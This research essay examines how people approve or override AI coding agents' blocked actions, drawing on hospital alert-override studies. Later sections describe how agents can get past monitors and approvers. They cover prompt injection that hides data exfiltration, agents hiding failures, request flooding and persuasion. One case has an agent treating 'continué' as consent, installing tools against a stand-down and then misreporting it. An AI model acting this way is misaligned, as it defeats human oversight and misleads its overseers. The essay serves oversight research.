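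In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), Masud, Cimino and Colicchio analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from a hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them. Only about a tenth of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70 per cent of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could perhaps safely suppress 52 to 70 per cent of the alerts.

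They also offer the less comfortable explanation that prescribers may be overriding by habit. The override rate was 98.5 per cent when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9 per cent when it was not. Someone weighing each alert would presumably treat the two differently, unless alerts about severe reactions were false just as often. A hundred thousand alerts are enough to measure the difference very precisely, but they don't show why it is so small.

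### Do inappropriate overrides harm patients?

The most cited figures come from the Boston intensive care units after the change of software. Researchers there reviewed 2,448 overrides and considered 81.6 per cent of them appropriate. Where the patient then received the drug, they looked for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medicine. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The odds of an event were about six times higher with an inappropriate override, even after adjustment for age, sex and how ill the patient was.

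The two headline rates are unweighted averages of the rates for five types of alert. Kidney alerts, an eighth of the overrides, therefore count as much as interaction alerts, which made up about three-quarters. For interaction alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0 per 100, so the gap is still roughly as large.

The meaning of the sixfold difference is less certain. The researchers found 56 events, but something other than the drug could have caused 52 of them. The most common event was a lengthened QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical rhythm that can lead to cardiac arrest. The reviewers counted a QT reading above a fixed threshold as an event, but they also used the patient's earlier reading to judge whether an override was appropriate. Patients who started close to the threshold were probably more likely to have an override judged inappropriate and to cross the threshold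 later, even if the drug had no effect. This may explain some of the difference.

Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied 1,418 overridden alerts about high doses at the same hospital. Among overrides after which the patient received the drug, they report 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides (1 event in 20 overrides) and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones (10 in 791). With only 11 events in total, a difference this large could easily be chance. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 and names Fisher's exact test, but that test gives about 0.24 on these counts.

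Patients received the drug after 63 per cent of appropriate overrides but only 13 per cent of inappropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers caught many of the errors. Across all overrides, including those that never led to a dose, there were 0.6 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 0.8 per 100 appropriate ones. In this hospital, inappropriate overrides of dose alerts were therefore no more likely to end in injury than appropriate ones, apparently because other people were still checking.

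Earlier studies found little sign of avoidable harm. In *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003), reviewers found three adverse events among patients whose physicians had overridden an alert and none where physicians had heeded it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Characteristics and consequences of drug allergy alert overrides* reports that 19 of 320 patients had an adverse event after an override, nine of them serious. The reviewers classed none of these events as preventable because they thought each override had been clinically justified. Poly and colleagues list both studies as showing more harm from inappropriate overrides, but the studies' abstracts do not support this.

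A physician can be right to override an alert because a sick patient needs a risky drug, and the drug may still harm the patient. Neither an adverse event nor an uneventful recovery proves whether the override was justified.

### Do the alerts themselves help?

An alert that prescribers override nine times in ten may still be useful if it prevents a serious error the tenth time. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. The randomised trials, which had stronger designs, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56). Most of the other studies compared prescribing before and after alerts were introduced, and only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal changes.

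Far fewer researchers looked at what happened to patients. Of the 11 studies in Bell and colleagues' results table that did, seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter hospital stay. AHRQ similarly found moderate-strength evidence that computerised ordering with alerts reduces medication errors and low-strength evidence that it prevents adverse drug events. AHRQ adds that researchers have generally measured the benefits and the harms, such as alert fatigue, in separate studies, which makes the net effect hard to estimate.

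Showing fewer, more relevant alerts looks promising. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a news item from AONL, an association of nurse leaders, describes a randomised trial in nine intensive care units. When the software showed alerts only for interactions that mattered in intensive care, staff gave 12 per cent fewer high-risk drug combinations. The reduction is modest, but it concerns what patients received, which an override rate does not measure.

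### How far to trust the reviewers

All of the appropriateness figures depend on people reading charts after the event. The reviewers were mostly pharmacists and physicians, though one of the two in Wong and colleagues' dose study was a research assistant. Agreement was usually high, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 in Poly and colleagues' review, partly because research teams typically wrote criteria for each type of alert and revised them until they agreed. Cho and colleagues kept revising until their reviewers agreed on more than 90 per cent of a trial batch of 50 overrides. High agreement after such a process shows that the reviewers applied the same rules, but those rules could still be too strict.

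Patient charts are also incomplete. The most common reason prescribers gave for overriding kidney alerts was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but Cho and colleagues sometimes struggled to find evidence of this in the charts, for both appropriate and inappropriate overrides. Prescribers may have had good reasons that nobody wrote down for some of the 70.6 per cent of overrides classed as inappropriate.

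Finally, overrides were not randomly assigned. In the Boston intensive care units, patients with inappropriate overrides stayed about two days longer. The overrides may have caused complications, but patients who are harder to treat also stay longer, take more drugs and require riskier treatment choices. Adjusting for a general illness score removes only part of the difference in how hard patients are to treat.

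### What carries over to coding agents

Some of these findings should apply almost unchanged to agents. The jump in Boston's override rates resembles the shifts that follow a change to an agent's monitor, and the re-entered orders in Seoul are the hospital equivalent of a bypass.

The hospital percentages don't carry over to AI agents, partly because a prescriber who overrides an alert is standing by an order they wrote, usually for a patient they know. An approver did not write the agent's command and may never have seen one like it. Approvers could be more willing to leave a block in place because they have no plan of their own to defend, but their overrides may also rest on less knowledge.

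A drug order also stays as it is until a person changes it, whereas a blocked agent can try again or try to persuade the user. This complicates the counting rule that worked in Seoul, where an order came back within 48 hours only if a physician decided to enter it again. A blocked command may come back only because the agent retried it, so an auditor who counted every repeat as an override would blame the approver for the agent's retries.

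Hospitals also have more people who can catch a harmful override before it does damage. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists then reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2 per cent of them. An approved command on a developer's machine usually runs within seconds, without a second person checking it. Where a second check exists, such as a colleague's review before new code goes live, a harmful override is less likely to do damage.

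The possible damage differs as well. In the dose study, one patient's blood pressure fell sharply after a dose of a heart drug, and the intensive care staff, who watch for such reactions, stopped the drug. A developer can often restore a deleted branch from another copy but can't take back a password that has reached a stranger. A drug order affects one patient, while a single command can delete the data of thousands of customers. A 5 per cent share of harmful overrides might therefore be tolerable for one kind of block and far too high for another.

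Agent overrides may also be harder to judge afterwards. Hospital reviewers could consult guidelines on drug interactions and on doses for patients with weak kidneys. Whether an agent should have deleted those branches depends largely on what the user meant, which a reviewer can't look up. The reviewer can ask the user, but the user often approved the deletion and may remember the request differently once the branches are gone.

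## How carefully do people judge agent actions, and does care wear off?

Hospital reviewers judge an override weeks or months later with the patient's chart in front of them, while someone supervising a coding agent decides in seconds, often after dozens of similar decisions. People often blame careless approvals on approval fatigue, the loss of scrutiny after many approval prompts. There is evidence for this, but in several experiments people approved a large share of bad actions before they had much time to get tired.

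### Overload and desensitisation

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two explanations for why people ignore alerts. One is overload, in which people receive more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss useful ones among the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to the same alert each time they see it, even if they receive few others. Removing useless alerts would address overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look may help more with desensitisation.

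Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The useful evidence comes from about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a flu vaccine. The records also contained drug alerts, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them, so acceptance had almost no room to fall further.

Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Those who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8 per cent of them, compared with 26.7 per cent for the rest. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference, so being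 busy apparently didn't by itself lower acceptance.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no decline over time in how often clinicians accepted them. If clinicians become desensitised to a reminder, acceptance should start high and then fall.

These results favour overload, though less strongly than they first appear to. A clinician who ignores a reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit, so low acceptance may cause more reminders and more repeats. The health centres had also used the same record system since 2003, so clinicians may have grown used to reminders in general long before the six new ones were added. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what overload would predict. An earlier study that the paper cites also found a decline over time, with the response rate to alerts about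 recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some found alerts exhausting to interpret, while one had stopped noticing them because they were "just part of the furniture". Others recognised a familiar alert from its title or layout, dismissed it at once and didn't feel fatigued. A quick override can therefore come from experience or exhaustion, and Newton and colleagues warn against inferring a mental state from override behaviour alone. Some doctors said that making an error had stopped them from clicking through alerts out of habit, but that the habit was likely to return.

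### A planted dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of how people approve a coding agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

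Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that testers approved 800 of the commands the classifier blocked and refused six that it allowed. The remaining figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
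| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People therefore approved 85 per cent of the commands that the classifier would have stopped. The habitual approver in the earlier illustration happened to override correct blocks at the same rate.

The testers were also a poor backup for the classifier. They refused 15 per cent of the commands it blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands looked less alarming to people too. If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, the testers and classifier together would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone.

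Care did seem to wear off. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. But if all the testers had been as careful as those who saw a dangerous command early, the overall approval rate would still have been about 83 per cent instead of 86, so most of the failure needs an explanation other than fatigue.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have worked fast and read little from the start. Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. The result also can't separate overload from desensitisation, because testers who had answered 50 prompts had both dealt with more useless requests and seen the same kind of box more often.

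### Why the experiment says little about overrides

The testers approved 85 per cent of the commands that a monitor would have blocked, but they saw only an ordinary approval prompt, with no warning from a monitor. People might read a command more closely if they knew a monitor had blocked it, so the share approved could be much lower with a warning. It might not be much lower if they had learned that most warnings were false alarms.

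Codex users also see so few blocks that hardly anyone would face 50 in one session. If approvers on a system like that do become less careful about overriding blocks, they probably picked up the habit from other prompts.

The testers also had little to lose. A chart from Anthropic describes them as "paid developers", but the code was not theirs and no employer's database was at risk. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do serious harm. Developers have much more reason to read a command carefully when it could delete their own work.

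The headline comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused every prompt or a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. To compare their judgment, we would also need to know how often each stopped harmless commands in the same sessions. Anthropic published the result while explaining why it was making auto mode the default, so poor human performance helped its case. The low refusal rate is still plausible, but I would not use it to estimate how often developers override correct blocks at work.

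Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to normal work, but users choose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The manual sessions may therefore have involved riskier work.

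### What developers do in everyday work

Many developers say they approve agent actions without reviewing them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. They were most careful about passwords and other sensitive files, but 21 per cent still often approved those actions without close review. The share was 36 per cent for access to the internet and outside services.

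Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers may feel safe skimming a command because they plan to read the code afterwards, but a command can delete a folder or send out a password without leaving any trace in the code.

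Developers who knew about the risks did not report closer review either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless. The survey relied on developers' own accounts, so perhaps those who follow the subject are more honest about their lapses.

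Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up on the information in permission prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or the amount of it. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

The best field data on changes over months come from code review. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests, which are code changes proposed for a project. On average, reviewers approved 30.5 per cent in the first half of their reviews and 36.6 per cent in the second. The rise was gradual, and 28 per cent of reviewers became less approving.

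Approval may have risen because reviewers were paying less attention or because the code got better. The data cover January to July 2025, when coding agents were improving quickly. Yu and colleagues also found no decline in the variety of words, technical detail or practical suggestions in reviewers' comments. This is mildly reassuring, but a reviewer who approves without reading may leave no comment to measure.

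*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time, as a possible sign of growing acquiescence. The trend in pull requests shows why that measure is not enough on its own. The paper also proposes planting known errors, which would show whether a reviewer has stopped looking or has fewer errors to find.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes had one that made a check fail. Participants readily noticed the failed checks but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. Some of those who missed a defect had run generic checks that could not have exposed it, and others had found evidence of it but misread it.

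In separate interviews with 12 regular users of AI, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that repeated success made checking seem less worthwhile. One person said they examined a system's work at first, then handed the work over to the system once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another began checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

This gives some reason to expect people to take more care with blocks than with routine prompts, because a block is also a visible sign that something may be wrong. But a failed check is much stronger evidence than a monitor's suspicion, especially if the monitor is often mistaken. The physicians in Seoul, who saw mostly irrelevant alerts, overrode about half of the relevant ones.

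### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic interprets this contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

That may well be true, but the two numbers can't establish it. Most prompts are routine, and even OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approves nearly all requests. Plans are more open to disagreement. A user who doesn't think a plan is dangerous may still reject it to get a better one, because it is too complicated or misses part of the task.

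The contrast does show that users of the same product can refuse often. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A shell command often gives them much less to compare. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Having something concrete to check may help people review carefully, although people who inspect diffs may just be more careful.

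### When people's own rules send an action back to them

The closest direct evidence on overrides comes from people who do not write software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people to supervise an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

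One group of 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group of 44, a model had already allowed eight actions, and each person judged the other ten, which included all seven overreaching ones. A third group of 35 first set their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. An "ask" rule works much like a soft block.

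The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to them, and they approved 133 (66.8 per cent). The people who answered a prompt for every action approved 40.3 per cent of the same kinds of overreach, and those with the model reviewer approved 46.1 per cent.

| Overreaching action | Every action prompted | Model reviewed first | Own "ask" rule |
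|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Call the airport about the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

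Selection pushes up the approval rate among rule-writers, so that rate isn't evidence that writing an "ask" rule makes people more permissive when the prompt arrives. Everyone in the first two groups saw all seven overreaching actions, but rule-writers saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Someone strongly opposed to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never", which would stop the action without a prompt. That person's likely refusal would then be missing from the 199 decisions.

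By a rough calculation, these missing refusals appear to explain only a small part of the difference between the two groups. Of the 245 overreaching actions in the rule-writing group, "never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. When these are counted along with the decisions people made at the prompt, 148 of the 245 actions (60.4 per cent) went ahead. That is still 20 percentage points more than the 40.3 per cent in the group that answered every prompt.

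The experiment can't show which part of the design caused the remaining gap. Rule-writers had thought about permissions in advance, received fewer prompts and may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also recruited extra people directly into the rule-writing group after random assignment ended. The result was similar among the first 94 participants, but only 16 were rule-writers.

Fatigue doesn't seem to be a good explanation. The rule-writers answered about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the group that approved the least. They spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for people who answered everything. They also approved some actions they had previously objected to. In 56 cases, a prompt asked a rule-writer to approve an action that they had said, before the simulated day, the assistant should never take. They approved the action in 24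 of those cases.

The group with the model reviewer resembles the override case more closely in one respect, because a model had declined to let through the actions these people saw. The model's selection was fairly precise, since seven of the ten actions that reached each person were overreaching. Yet people in this group approved overreaching actions at least as often as people who were prompted about every action. The prompts did not say that anything was wrong, so this result is weak evidence of how people respond to an explicit objection.

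An approval in this study was not necessarily a mistake, either. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, which seems harmless. Without that action, the approval rates are 32, 40 and 61 per cent. The pretend user was also entitled to decide that travel insurance was worth $12 after all. No one's money or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. The 66.8 per cent figure shows that people often approve actions beyond the original task when the system asks, including some they had earlier said they would never allow. For these reasons, it is not an estimate of how often people override correct blocks.

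### What an approver can see in a prompt

A careful person can still approve a dangerous action if the approval prompt does not show what the action does. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, for example by switching the prompts off. In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to make a good decision.

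A prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the file contains. A build command can likewise run a hidden script that reads the user's private login key and changes their settings. Even someone who reads either command carefully can't tell from it what would happen. They would need to open the script, and perhaps the outside software it relies on.

This changes what we can infer about the approver from a harmful override. If the prompt showed only a command whose effects were hidden elsewhere, the override may be due more to a bad interface than to a tired person. How often this happens is unclear. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports, which are not a random sample of agent use, and 83 of the 290 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. People may also be more likely to report that an agent deleted their files than that they approved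 the command.

Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a system that lets an agent's commands run but keeps their file changes in a separate area. It then shows the user which files the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted, and the user can keep or discard the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. The tests did not measure whether real users would have rejected them.

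Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can see the problem only by connecting the request to something the agent did several steps earlier.

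The experiment had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each person judged six legitimate and six malicious requests. The plainest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence, for example by showing that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

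| Interface | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Better information cut approvals of malicious actions by more than half from the plainest interface to the consequence view, while approvals of legitimate actions fell by only six points. Decisions took about twice as long, which is a minor delay for a rare block but would be a heavy burden over hundreds of routine prompts.

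The benefit of stating the consequence over showing a complete log is less certain. After adjustment, people approved malicious requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the consequence view than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. When requests depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 malicious requests with each interface.

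An improvement like this could be hard to see in an override rate. Suppose the same approval rates applied to blocks from the original monitor in the earlier illustration, where 17 per cent of blocks are correct. Moving from the short description to the consequence view would cut harmful overrides by 56 per cent, but the override rate would only fall from about 85 to 75 per cent, because people would still override most of the mistaken blocks with either interface.

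Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, and participants had only 12 to judge. A developer who rarely sees a malicious request has less reason to read the evidence, however well an interface presents it. The consequence statement also has to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues wrote accurate statements for the experiment, but in testing, the monitor that would produce them in practice detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. They did not test whether people would notice a confident but wrong statement.

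## Can the agent talk or wear the approver into it?

A hospital alert is fixed text, but a blocked coding agent can influence the approver's decision. It can write the explanation the approver reads and, if the approver refuses, ask again in different words.

The agent may also ask for approval when stopping would leave a task half done. Suppose an agent has spent 40 minutes converting a customer database to a new format when a monitor blocks the last command. The approver must then choose between a risky command and a partly converted database. Someone who would have rejected the plan at the start might reasonably allow its last step.

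An agent can get approval by giving a sound reason, describing the action misleadingly, asking repeatedly, or treating a vague reply as permission. All four can produce the same log entry, but only a sound reason is evidence that the block was mistaken.

### When the agent has a good reason

Agents often have information that the monitor lacks. In the case of the old branches, the agent may have checked that the user created every branch on its list and that all the work in them exists elsewhere. If the agent explains this and the user confirms it, the override corrects a mistaken block.

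Codex gives the agent the reviewer's written rationale, so the agent can address the objection. Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to return the reason for a denial too, but in most sessions the agent now receives only a fixed notice. Sharing the reason could also help an agent tailor an excuse to the objection.

An agent can give the approver a false explanation without intending to deceive, because the agent itself may be mistaken. Anthropic's list of reasons an agent might do damage includes honest mistakes, such as assuming that a shared resource is a test copy or that a colleague's branch is its own. An explanation is therefore most useful when it includes something the approver can check elsewhere, such as who created each branch.

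### When the description is misleading

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker has taken control of the agent, which adds a hidden copy to an outside address. The agent's approval request leaves out that copy but is otherwise accurate, so the approver has no reason to object.

Agents sometimes leave out important facts even when nobody is attacking them. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 AI models 200 tasks in which something was broken or missing. When agents could not open the file they needed, they often guessed an answer and did not mention the failure. GPT-4.1 did this least often, in 27.5 per cent of those tasks, and Kimi K2 most often, in 97.5 per cent. In other tasks, some agents made up a missing file and presented it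 as a successful download.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and some tasks required a fixed format, such as multiple choice, that left little room to mention a problem. Guo and colleagues also studied final reports, not requests for approval, but an agent that leaves a failure out of its final report could presumably leave one out of a request to lift a block.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an agent deceives them. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users, and gave each person three of nine tasks. Every task included a staged attack on the agent. In a hiring task, a hidden note in one applicant's CV changed the agent's ranking. In an email task, a malicious message made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

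Each person received one of three kinds of warning: a single disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By that count, 8.6 per cent of people noticed with the disclaimer, 20.0 per cent with the reminder and 25.0 per cent with the alert. Fewer could correctly describe the attack, 2.7 per cent with the disclaimer and 17.2 per cent with the alert.

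It is unclear what these percentages measure. The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results table has groups of 183, 60 and 60. The paper also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28 per cent) noticed an attack, which is higher than the rate in any group. Perhaps the percentages refer to tasks, and the 85 are people who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

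Of these warnings, the interrupting alert is the most like a block. It helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web search task, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8 per cent with the disclaimer to 50 per cent with the alert. In the email task, it rose only from 9.3 to 15 per cent. Some people who missed the deception trusted the agent more because of the warnings. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

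Technical skill didn't seem to help. With the disclaimer, people with advanced IT skills noticed something 6.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.6 per cent for everyone else. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The study suggests that many approvers would miss a misleading description, even after a warning. However, its participants were completing tasks with an agent, not deciding whether to lift a block. It also had no comparison group with an honest agent, so we can't tell how many people would have found ordinary output unusual.

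### Asking again

Even a careful approver may eventually say yes if the agent keeps asking. The careful approver in the earlier illustration overrides 5 per cent of correct blocks. If each request had an independent 5 per cent chance of approval, the agent would have a 14 per cent chance of getting a yes within three requests and a 40 per cent chance within ten. Real requests aren't independent, though, because an approver might become suspicious at the fourth identical request or give in to make the requests stop.

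Repeated requests can also make the override rate misleading. An approver might say yes to 5 per cent of requests to run harmful actions, however often the agent asks. If the agent asks up to ten times about each action, 40 per cent of those actions eventually run. Counting each request as a separate block would make this approver look much safer than they are.

Codex and Claude Code both stop the agent after repeated denials by the monitor, but other software may have no such limit. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages used to build or run agents, not including Codex or Claude Code. In seven of the packages, they could measure whether anything limited the number of approval requests within a run, and nothing did. In five of those seven, an agent could raise 20 requests in a single turn.

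They also simulated an agent that flooded an approver with requests. The agent always succeeded when its requests were not limited, and succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time when they were. The simulated approver's error rate was an assumption, so these figures do not predict how real people would behave.

### One word taken as consent

The best-documented case of an agent treating an ambiguous reply as approval comes from a research lab at the University of Cincinnati. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes six agents that helped run the lab. The main agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run commands on the lab's system. An oversight agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the others' work.

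The head of the lab had shown both agents information about a new developer tool. The main agent recommended "immediate installation", but the oversight agent objected that nobody had properly examined the security risks. The head of the lab decided to wait. The oversight agent then told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked the main agent for any insights from the day. The agent replied that the lab's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. The head of the lab answered "continué", which they normally used to mean "keep talking". The agent wrote in Spanish that it would install the tool "with your approval" and ran the first installation command in the same turn, before anyone could answer.

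That command stopped at a confirmation prompt. The agent ran it again with an option that answers yes automatically, which installed 107 add-ons and overwrote the list of the lab's own 17. The agent then installed a program for the whole machine and tried to install another with administrator rights, but the system blocked it. Eight minutes after the agent overwrote the list, the head of the lab asked what it was installing and told it to stop.

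The next day, the main agent told the oversight agent that the installation had failed because another program was missing. It did not mention that nobody had approved the installation. The oversight agent found and removed the machine-wide program in a routine review, but it missed the 107 add-ons and the damaged list. A fuller investigation found them three days after the incident.

The stand-down in this case was only a message, and no policy engine or monitor checked the agent's commands, so strictly speaking nobody overrode a block. But an auditor who relied on the agent's own words would have found an installation made "with your approval" and might have counted an override that nobody had decided to make.

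Cuadros and Maiga do not claim that the forwarded thread caused the installation. The agent had already recommended the tool, and it had instructions both to ask when uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". It later said the benefits had seemed great enough to cancel the stand-down, but they do not treat this after-the-fact explanation as reliable evidence of why it acted. One of the two authors built the system and took part in the conversation, though the account relies mainly on logs. A single case can't show how often this happens.

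Monitors can make a similar mistake. When Claude Code's classifier misjudges consent, it has often found what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action, without checking whether the user agreed to the new action's full effects. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

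"Continué" would clearly fail Claude Code's rule that a message must name the action specifically to override a soft block. The rule may occasionally make users repeat themselves, but that is a minor inconvenience when the action is hard to undo.

### When the approver pushes back

An approver with doubts can question the agent, but that may only produce more persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and three colleagues wrote up the study as *GenAI as a Power Persuader*.

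The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned the model's recommendation, it first added statistics that supported it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them that it was making an effort, but it kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider range of arguments.

This study warrants caution for several reasons. Stackpole (2026), writing in *Harvard Business Review*, gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because only some of them challenged the model. Downes, a commentator on education technology, notes that this version of GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending the recommendation may not have been wrong. Walsh doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds.

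Models can also give in too easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accept a conflicting answer more often when a user raises it in a follow-up message than when the models compare both answers side by side. An agent might therefore defend a bad command or abandon a good one when an approver questions it, and neither response is strong evidence of whether the command is safe.

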